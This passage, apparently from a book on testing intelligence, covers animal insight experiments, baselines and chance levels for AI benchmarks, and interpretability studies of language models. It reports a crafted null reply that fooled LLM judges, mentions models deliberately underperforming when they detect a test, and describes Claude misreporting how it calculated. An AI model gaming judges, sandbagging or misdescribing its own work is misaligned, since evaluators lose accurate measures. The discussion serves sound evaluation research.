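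A young chimpanzee named Koko solved the box problem in about 15 minutes and then seemed to lose the solution. Over the following days he stared at the box, kicked it and threw it about, and he did not use it successfully again for 19 days. A sudden solution may therefore not last, although Thorndike's test for reasoning required it to.

### Pigeons with the right training

Köhler knew little about what most of his apes had done before he tested them. He had given one ape, Koko, a box to play with shortly before the first test, and Koko had pushed it around and sat on it. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, controlled their animals' past experience by using pigeons, which don't normally push boxes or climb on them.

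The researchers taught some of their 11 pigeons to push a small box towards a green spot placed in different positions. In separate sessions, with the box fixed to the floor, the birds learnt to climb on it and peck a toy banana. They also learnt that jumping and flying at the banana did not work. The researchers never rewarded them for pushing the box towards the banana. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere and there was no green spot.

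| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a target, climbing and pecking | 4 | All solved the problem |
| The same, but without learning that jumping and flying fail | 1 | Jumped and flew at first, then solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Pushing without a target, climbing and pecking | 2 | Pushed aimlessly; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking only | 2 | Never pushed the box |
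| Pecking only | 2 | Failed even with the box under the banana |

The first three birds with full training behaved much like Sultan. They stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then suddenly pushed the box towards the banana, correcting its course as they went. They stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. The fourth bird took 24 minutes, but solved the problem within four minutes after the researchers dimmed the bright filming lights.

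Epstein and colleagues explained most of the pigeons' behaviour through their training. The box and the banana prompted different habits, which competed at first and made the birds look puzzled. Once a bird had pushed the box under the banana, it was in the situation in which it had learnt to climb. The researchers were less sure why the birds pushed the box towards the banana. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (1987) describes a later experiment in which Epstein put the box behind a door. A pigeon that had also learnt to open doors combined all four skills.

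These results show that we should also expect a sudden, smooth and new solution from an animal that combines habits it already has. Suddenness is therefore poor evidence for choosing between insight and habit, though the results don't prove that Sultan lacked insight. The controls also rule out luck as the explanation for the pigeons' success, since birds without directed pushing either failed or wandered about until one of them succeeded.

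One could also argue that combining old skills in a new situation is a modest kind of intelligence, whatever the mechanism. People may resist this view because the behaviour has been explained so completely. As Turing noted, we are less inclined to see intelligence in something once we can explain and predict it.

### Changing the surface or the principle

A transfer test changes how a problem looks but keeps the principle the same. An animal that has learnt to respond to a colour or a place should fail, while one that has learnt the principle should still succeed. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, repeated Epstein's experiment with two birds, which solved the original problem in 128 and 166 seconds. The researchers then tested transfer by replacing the plain wooden box with a red one that the birds had stood on but never pushed. Both birds pushed it under the banana, though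 they took about eight and ten minutes.

This could mean that the pigeons understood what a box was for, or only that the red box looked like the old one. Cook and Fowler also tried the reverse, using objects that looked similar but differed in what they could do. They trained two pigeons, one of them new, to push two blue boxes equally well. One box had a flat top, and the other was topped with a funnel and metal spikes, so a bird couldn't stand on it. A pigeon that understood why it was moving a box should have chosen the flat-topped one.

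Neither bird did so consistently. The first pushed both boxes around for about ten minutes in each of two tests and never reached the banana. The second reached it in all three of its tests, but in one of them it moved the spiked box 302 centimetres and the flat one 183. When it had only the flat box, the same bird reached the banana in 24 seconds. It could tell the boxes apart, since it quickly learnt to push only the spiked one when that earned food.

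This is fairly good evidence that the pigeons didn't understand the task, although two birds is a very small sample. They had also only practised standing on other boxes, so perhaps they had never learnt that spikes make a box useless.

Some animals solve a task and a simple variation of it but fail a harder transfer. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks*, Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006) gave eight rooks a tube in which they lost the food if they pulled it over the wrong hole. Seven learnt to avoid this trap, and they still succeeded when the harmless hole beside it was changed. When the researchers rearranged the tube so that no familiar feature marked the trap, only one of the seven succeeded, a difference that the first test alone would not have shown.

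Researchers have adapted such problems for AI systems. Entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, trained programs to find food in a simulated arena without knowing exactly which tests they would face. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared the programs with children aged 6 to 10 on some of the same tests. The programs did about as well as the children at simple navigation, but worse when they had to take a detour or remember food that had gone out of sight. These programs are now very old, but the comparison shows how an overall score can hide which abilities are missing.

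### The cost of caution

Each of these designs can rule out a simpler explanation. Researchers who follow Morgan's canon go further and prefer the simpler explanation until it is ruled out, so they can overlook real intelligence. In terms of Turing's factor principle, the canon sets low starting odds for the higher ability. When an experiment can't separate the two explanations, the conclusion that the behaviour is "mere habit" therefore comes from the canon rather than the evidence.

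Köhler made a similar complaint about colleagues who preferred explanations based on chance and habit for the sake of scientific economy. He wrote that a science only a few decades old had no reason to get by with the few ideas it already had, "economizing on facts what one does not wish to spend on theories".

It is also unclear which explanation is simpler. "The pigeon understood the problem" is short, while Epstein's account relies on a long training history and several principles of learning. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that when closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that similar mental processes are responsible. His argument applies to chimpanzees and people, but much less to pigeons and not at all to machines.

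Morgan later added that his canon allows a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the ability. Used this way, the canon is a sensible reminder to test the simpler explanation first, though it doesn't justify stopping there.

### Errors as evidence

In a 2015 conference talk, *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor blamed the lack of progress in this field on "success-testing", which checks only whether an animal can solve a problem. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) describe the underlying difficulty as a many-to-one mapping problem, because many different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. They recommend looking for a process's signature, meaning its characteristic errors, biases and limits.

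Suppose two animals choose the larger of two piles of food 75% of the time. One estimates the amounts, so it is right 95% of the time with 4 pieces against 8, but only 55% with 7 against 8. The other counts accurately but pays attention on only half the trials and guesses on the rest, so it scores 75% on both comparisons. Their average scores are the same, so researchers need to look at the score for each comparison to tell them apart. An animal that chose at random would score about 50% on both comparisons.

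The same approach works with language models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A program that simply applied the rule would find both equally easy, so GPT-4 must have relied partly on what text usually looks like. In 2024 the same researchers found that o1, an early model trained to reason at length, did much better but still showed a weaker form of the bias. (Tests of whether a system answers consistently when the wording changes follow a similar logic.)

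A system with such a bias may still grasp the rule. People also misread unlikely sentences, and a person who decoded half a message might guess the rest. An error pattern is most informative when researchers can predict which errors each process should produce.

The philosopher Sepehr Razavi is more doubtful, and in the talk *Old ideas, new twist* questions whether signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem, and whether other researchers had overlooked it. The first doubt is reasonable, because different processes can produce the same errors as well as the same successes. Block's programmers, for example, could have included a person's typical mistakes in their table. Looking at errors makes it harder for rival explanations to fit the evidence, but it can't rule them all out.

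### Animals that gain from being unpredictable

Disordered movement can help an animal escape a predator, though most of these methods treat disorder as a sign that an animal has no solution. Biologists call such behaviour protean, after Proteus, a Greek god who kept changing shape to avoid capture. Like random choices in the game of matching pennies, it gives an opponent no pattern to exploit.

In the 1960s the biologist Kenneth Roeder played bat-like sounds to moths in flight. Moths that heard the sound faintly usually turned and flew away from it. Those close to the loudspeaker dived, looped and tumbled in ways that he could not predict. The tumbling began when the sound started and depended on how loud it was. This suggests that the moths were responding to the sound and had not simply lost control, since clumsy moths would have tumbled just as often in silence.

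Domenici, Booth and colleagues (2008), in *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories*, found that cockroaches tend to run at roughly 90, 120, 150 or 180 degrees from a threat, and almost never towards it. If a cockroach chose evenly among four such directions, a predator that knew them all would still guess right only a quarter of the time. The directions form a clear pattern when measured from the threat, but would look random to an observer who didn't know where the threat was.

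Neither animal is a random machine, because its range of possible actions depends on its situation, even though its choice among them does not. But this is weak evidence of intelligence. Natural selection could have favoured ancestors that fled erratically, even if none of them understood why it worked, and under Morgan's canon that is the explanation to test first. As with the guard and the switched-off server, one could test it by changing the situation, for example by using a predator that the animal can escape by only one route, and seeing whether the animal learns to take that route.

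## Scoring AI systems against guessing and doing nothing

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them, rather than interviews with a judge. The result is usually a percentage, which makes systems easy to compare but means little until we know what a machine could score without the ability being tested. A score of 40% is worse than guessing on yes/no questions, a little better than guessing on questions with four options, and possibly very good on a test where guesses almost never work.

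### Yes/no questions

Chris McKinstry proposed the minimum intelligent signal test as an alternative to Turing's game. The tester asks only yes/no questions and counts how many the machine gets right. McKinstry collected about 80,000 such questions, including "Is Earth a planet?", "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" and "Do people sometimes lie?" A machine that tosses a coin for each answer scores 50% on average. McKinstry thought a program that kept doing much better than this, on questions it had never seen, must have some intelligence. He wanted to find out whether a program had any intelligence, not how much.

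The test avoids some weaknesses of the imitation game, since slang and typing errors can't help a machine that is allowed to answer only "yes" or "no". A few dozen questions are enough to rule out a machine that answers by tossing a coin, as the earlier calculations showed.

A machine that always answered "yes" would get all three of the questions above right. If "yes" were the correct answer to 70% of McKinstry's collection, this machine would score 70%, while the coin-tosser would still score 50%. This machine is a null model, a program that ignores the task and gives the same output, or none, every time. The tester can remove its advantage by asking equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. Otherwise, the right baseline is the best score that any program could get while ignoring the questions, which may be well above the score for random answers.

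Memorised answers are a problem here too. Critics of the test pointed out that a program might have stored the answer to whether the sun is bigger than a foot but be unable to say whether it is bigger than a hand or an egg yolk. Varying the question is a simple transfer test, like the ones researchers use with animals.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a machine takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It knows 20 of the answers and picks at random on the other 80, so it gets about 20 of those right by luck and scores 40%. We can work backwards from the score to what the machine knew:

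share known = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Here that is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, or 20%. Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer gives the same result, since 60 wrong answers remove 20 of the 40 marks. The formula has the same form as Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, except that it uses a perfect score where theirs uses the score the model's abilities would allow.

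The correction assumes that the machine either knows an answer or has no idea. A machine that never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options will score 50%. The formula will then credit it with knowing a third of the answers, which is literally false but a fair allowance for partial knowledge.

The correction is also accurate only on average. On a 20-question test with four options, a pure guesser's score typically differs from 25% by about ten percentage points, so its corrected score typically differs from zero by about 13 points. And we can't use the correction to identify which right answers were guesses.

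### Null models and do-nothing agents

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving out a baseline can be a serious mistake when a language model marks a test of written replies. A baseline may seem unnecessary on such a test because a random guess is almost never right.

Zheng and colleagues built a null model that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction, and tested it on three benchmarks with automatic judges. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjusting for reply length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These scores were as high as those of the top-ranked models.

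The researchers had designed the reply to mislead the judge, so the results don't mean that other high-scoring models were ignoring their instructions. But they show that a high rating from one of these judges could not, on its own, rule that out. Zheng and colleagues asked benchmark designers to add defences against cheating. One easy defence is to have a person read some of the winning replies, although the researchers warned that a determined cheat could make the trick harder to notice.

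A null model can also succeed without deception. τ-bench tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, on simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and makes changes that the company's written policy allows. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one. On some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's messages contain particular information.

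*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. The database should therefore be unchanged at the end, and the task requires no particular message, so an agent that does nothing passes.

Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that printed all the data would pass 40% and 9.6%, because its output would include the information a task requires.

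The airline test has 50 public tasks, so 38% is 19 of them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores for 14 language models on these tasks, all run with the same agent software. The table shows some of those scores alongside the do-nothing agent's.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% |
| Does nothing | 38% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 30% |
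| o3, medium effort | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% |

At least seven of the 14 models, which are now old, scored below the do-nothing agent. That agent passes all 19 tasks that require no change and fails the other 31. GPT-5 passed 15 tasks, so it must have failed at least four of those 19. The low scores don't mean that an airline would have been better off with no agent. GPT-5's 15 passes, for example, may include bookings that the do-nothing agent could never make.

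The correction for guessing doesn't work here. It would lower Claude Opus 4.1's score from 54% to about 26% by assuming that the model did nothing whenever it didn't know what to do, but real agents tend to do something, and it is often wrong. Separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that require none would be more informative. The do-nothing agent would get 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second.

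This way of scoring remained in use after Zhu and colleagues described the flaw. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used τ-bench in February 2026 and praised its comparison of databases as "rigorous". The comparison is rigorous in that the same final database always gets the same mark, but an agent can still earn that mark by doing nothing.

The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, also has 50 airline tasks. In November 2026, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compared the benchmark's built-in scoring with three other evaluators and with human labels. One of the evaluators checks the agent's changes to the database when the agent commits to them. Such a check could catch a change that breaks the airline's policy, but an agent that never changes anything would not fail it. To catch that agent, a benchmark has to require some evidence of work, such as looking up the ticket and telling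 the customer why a refund isn't possible. It should at least publish the do-nothing score beside the others.

### Random play in ARC-AGI-3

An agent that does nothing makes no progress in a game it has to win, but one that presses buttons at random may eventually win. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

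An earlier preview of the benchmark had scoring rules that were fairly lenient toward random play. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game.

A level might have four buttons, which the player must press in the correct sequence of six presses. The level restarts after every six presses. There are 4,096 possible sequences, so a random player needs about 24,600 presses on average and has a 98% chance of completing the level within 96,000. A person who worked out the rule after 20 presses would get no more credit for the level than a random player who completed it, unless there was a tie.

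The full version instead scores how efficiently a player uses its actions compared with people. A player can still act at random, but the random player in this example would use over 1,000 times as many actions as the person and so would earn almost nothing. The benchmark in effect compares scores with human performance, whereas the correction for guessing compares them with chance. Both methods prevent a machine from scoring well by luck, but the human comparison also penalises a systematic search that is thorough but slow.

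R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. It used fewer moves than a typical human player on 96% of the levels it finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that brute-force methods still need many more actions than people. Advanced models, by contrast, are generally about as efficient as people once they have figured out how a game works.

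In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On the 25 public games, it used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline, which neither luck nor exhaustive search can explain.

Familiarity with a test's puzzles is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, warns that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles can lose their value as developers train models on similar ones. The designers therefore made the new games unfamiliar and interactive, and kept some of them private.

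A low score can also be misleading. MindStudio, a software company, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize gives to every developer. The same model scored 37 points higher with software that gave it a better memory of its own reasoning, so the lower score understated what it could do.

### Being right every time

A machine that understands a simple question should be able to answer it again later, and to answer a slightly different one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, bases its score on this idea. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

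The benchmark has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three close variants. It tests 18 models on repeated attempts as well as on the variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across both repeats and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. The weakest models did far worse, and one had a gap of 80 percentage points between its score for being right in at least one of four tries and its score for being right consistently.

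Requiring consistent success is a good way to exclude luck, since a coin-tosser has only a 6% chance of getting four yes/no questions right in a row. If one success in four tries is enough, the coin-tosser passes 94% of the time. Developers who report only whether a model ever solved a problem are therefore more likely to count lucky guesses as successes, although this matters less when there are many possible answers.

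Repeats alone can't exclude a null model, because a null model is perfectly consistent. The do-nothing airline agent passes the same 38% of tasks however many times it repeats them, and a program that always answered "four" would get the question about the mugs right every time. Variants with different correct answers reveal a null model, so a test of consistency needs both repeats and variants.

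Independent mistakes would explain some of the fall from 97% to 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions and gets the rest right will still score 97%, however often the tester repeats the questions. Repetition therefore shows whether a model makes random slips or has a fixed weakness, which a single try would not reveal.

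Researchers can use repetition with people in the same way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 70 people questions about everyday cause and effect, and later repeated the ones they had got wrong. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first, though this varied with the type of question, so at least some of the mistakes were not momentary lapses. People are not perfectly reliable either, and a fair comparison with a model would require them to answer all the same repeats and variants.

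The benchmark's scores don't measure how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. A random sample of easy questions would presumably produce fewer mistakes.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still reason well from the wrong count. I would therefore treat low consistency on this exam primarily as evidence about visual perception rather than intelligence.

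### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, discourages guessing. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. An answer with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 of a mark on average.

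The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance. We can work out roughly how two models' answers were divided from their accuracy and hallucination rates at the benchmark's launch in 2025. The last row is a null model.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
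| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but got a lower score because it guessed so often. Only three leading models scored above zero at the launch, so the null model would have done at least as well as all the others without answering any questions. Its hallucination rate would also have been 0%, which is why that rate means little unless we look at accuracy too.

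GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%. Suppose two other models had these same rates, but each answered half the questions correctly. The first would give a wrong answer to about 40% of all questions and the second to 13%. Both would score 50% on an ordinary test, but they would score about 10 and 37 on the Omniscience Index.

A low rate together with good accuracy is evidence that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, which no random machine can do. A high rate is harder to interpret, because some wrong answers may be guesses and others may be false beliefs learned from the training data. Repeating the question would help tell them apart here too, since a guess is likely to change and a false belief isn't.

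### Scores at and below chance

A coin-tosser gets five or fewer of 20 yes/no questions right about 2% of the time, so a score this low is some evidence that the machine is not tossing a coin, just as a score of 15 or more would be. Getting all 20 wrong by chance is as unlikely as getting all 20 right, and reversing the answers would give a perfect score. A machine that gets every question wrong must therefore have some information about the right answers, even if it uses that information badly.

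A machine can score worse than guessing for several ordinary reasons. It may have confused the labels for the two options, or the answer key may be wrong. It may also rely on a clue that usually points in the wrong direction, like the judges who took ELIZA's rudeness for a sign of humanity. A capable system may also underperform on purpose. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) mention in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that models may do so when they detect a test.

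Before looking for such an explanation, we need to check that the score really is below chance. A recent example is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. *TASTE* asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

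A coin-tosser would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about five. A score differs significantly from chance, at the usual 5% level, only if it is at least 56 or at most 36.

| Pairs right | Score | How often a coin-tosser does this well or better, or this badly or worse |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 77% | Less than once in a million |
| 55 | 60% | 4% (this well or better) |
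| 41 | 45% | 17% (this badly or worse) |
| 38 | 41% | 6% (this badly or worse) |
| 36 | 39% | 2% (this badly or worse) |

Fable 5 got 55 pairs right (60%), one short of the standard. Its score was also the highest of many models. If 20 people answered by tossing coins, the best of them would get at least 55 right about half the time. The researchers' 77% is far above what guessing would be likely to produce, so the test can detect agreement as strong as theirs. The test is too short to detect a weaker ability reliably, since distinguishing 60% from guessing takes about 194 questions.

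Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, or between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A score slightly below 50% is also unremarkable, because someone guessing by coin toss would score below 50% about 46% of the time. A low score would justify looking for a cause other than luck only if it were 39% or less.

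Even this calculation slightly overstates how unlikely unusual scores are to arise by chance. It treats the 92 pairs as independent coin tosses, but the same proposal can appear in up to ten of them. If a model rated one good proposal poorly for an irrelevant reason, it could get ten pairs wrong. A model whose preferences were unrelated to quality would therefore stray further from 50%, in either direction, than one that tossed a coin for each pair.

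A score near chance also doesn't prove that a model is guessing, because an average can hide opposite results. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Random guessing would score that high less than once in 1,000 attempts. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. This systematic bias can cancel out real knowledge in the overall score.

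The answer key is uncertain too. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, hardly better than chance. After discussion, it was 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence, and 77% when Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs with a clear difference in ratings. A model with excellent judgement might lose marks for disagreeing with some of the remaining labels.

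Models can look more capable on tests with a more objective result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models chose experiments on eight research problems, while a separate program wrote the code. The score depended on the experiments' results and the computing time they took, so no human had to judge which idea was better. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts to reach the same results, although the estimate of its advantage ranged from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Choosing good experiments and predicting which proposals researchers will prefer are different skills, so a model could do well at the first and no better than chance at the second.

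## Looking inside the machine

Asking two machines the same questions won't show which one has stored the right answers and which one works them out. Someone who looks inside may be able to tell at once, because the lookup-table machine contains an enormous list and the syllable-counting machine contains rules about syllables. Language models are harder to read because nobody wrote the rules they follow. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts text well, and researchers then have to find out what those numbers do.

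### How a language model picks a word

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a random draw picks the next token, and the process starts again with that token added to the text. The formula includes a setting called the temperature, T:

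P(token) = e^(score / T) / (sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

Suppose a model has begun its answer to Turing's question about "a spring day" with "It wouldn't", and only four tokens could come next.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scan | 4 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| fit | 3 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| rhyme | 2 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| banana | −4 | 0.02% | 0.00001% |

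Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest scores. Two runs would choose different words about 49% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 23% of the time at 0.5. The model would write "banana" about once in 4,500 draws at the higher setting and once in ten million at the lower one. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so its choice is not random.

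The draw is random, but its probabilities depend on the question, so the model is not a random machine. If somebody asks for the capital of France instead, "scan" becomes very unlikely. Turing's computer chose among several values close to π in the same way. A model becomes a random machine if the temperature is high enough. At T = 100, "scan" would be only 8% more probable than "banana", and with a full vocabulary the output would be gibberish whatever the question.

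A language model could be both random and intelligent. It draws its words by chance from probabilities that it has learnt to calculate, so any intelligence it has must lie in the calculation.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known argument that there is no intelligence in the calculation comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data based on how often they go together, without reference to meaning. They argued that the training data contains only text, whereas meaning connects text to something outside it, such as what a speaker intends. In their view, readers find the output meaningful because they are used to fluent text having an author who meant something by it.

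Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea a year earlier with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns to predict the islanders' messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. The deception works until a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

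A current language model would answer the islander sensibly. Bender and Koller could reply that it has read a great deal about bears and sticks, and that a parrot with a very large memory would do the same. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model understands.

The argument barely depends on the word "stochastic", which means involving chance, because setting the temperature to zero removes the chance without giving the model any more contact with the world. The objection about meaning is also separate from the question of intelligence, if we follow Block in distinguishing the ability to solve problems from the property of being about something. For example, a machine could add correctly without its numerals referring to anything.

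Choi replies to Searle's similar claim that manipulating symbols can never amount to understanding. A Chinese speaker can ask for the product of any two numbers, so there are infinitely many possible questions. A finite rulebook that answered them all could not list the answers, so it would have to contain a method of multiplying. Choi concludes that, wherever we can specify what counts as correct, the right arrangement of procedures is enough to produce correct answers. This is a good argument against the idea that symbol manipulation can only be repetition, but we can't infer from it what any particular model does. Real models make mistakes with large numbers, and a reader of sonnets can't specify what counts as correct. Researchers have to look inside a model to investigate whether it repeats its training data or calculates.

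### A network that stopped memorising

A language model's network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each producing a number that affects later layers. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of parts that together perform a task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes a common method, activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one question and records one part's output, then runs it on a second question and replaces that part's output with the recorded value. If the answer changes, that part matters to the task. Another method, ablation, switches the part off or replaces its output with an average.

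An early success came from a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add numbers on a clock face with 113 positions, where 100 + 50 = 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for training. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. Its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training questions.

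By then the network had learnt a method in which it treats each number as a turn of a dial, adds two turns together and checks which answer matches the result. It uses five dials at once. Each unit moves the hand 14 positions on the first dial, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. One dial is not enough, because on the first dial eight units move the hand 112 positions, just short of a full turn, so the wrong answer 45 lands next to the right answer 37.

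The network scores each match with a cosine, which is 1 when the hands coincide and close to −1 when they point in opposite directions. 45 scores 0.998 on the first dial but −0.99 on the second. If all five dials counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

To check this explanation, the researchers removed the five corresponding frequencies from the network's output, and its performance fell to chance. When they kept only these frequencies, performance improved slightly. A network that had memorised separate answers should not depend so heavily on five frequencies.

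Nanda and colleagues then repeated the test at different stages of training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them increasingly, but its performance hardly changed on either the training questions or the others. Over the following 4,600 passes, its performance on the other questions improved suddenly as the memorised answers faded. Training had penalised large internal numbers, and the method needed smaller ones than the memorised answers did.

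During those 8,000 passes, the network was switching from recalling answers to working them out, but its scores did not show the change. This is very good evidence that inspecting a network can reveal a difference that its behaviour does not. However, the network was tiny and had a single task, and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a model that generates images had learnt the same kind of trigonometry. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task, so two networks that both add perfectly may do it differently.

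### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

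When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One produced an estimate near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The second path works like a small lookup table, and the researchers compare it with the single-digit sums that many people know by heart. Claude had therefore memorised part of the method, but not the answer to this question.

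The model also used the entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. We would expect this if the model was adding, since 9 and 9 make 18. If it had simply stored the date of this citation, we would not expect the last digit to change in that way.

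The researchers used a similar swap to test whether Claude reasons in steps. Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Claude must have been using the state to find the capital, although the researchers also found a shortcut that ran alongside this reasoning.

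The researchers also tested a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They had taken the most probable token at every step, so chance played no part in the original couplet, and Jefferson's "chance fall of symbols" is a poor description of it.

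Claude's explanation of its addition was wrong. When asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learnt to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. Claude also described calculating the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, they did find the intermediate step it had described. One model can therefore remember, calculate or guess, depending on the question, and its explanations are not a reliable guide to which it has done.

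### Arithmetic from narrow rules

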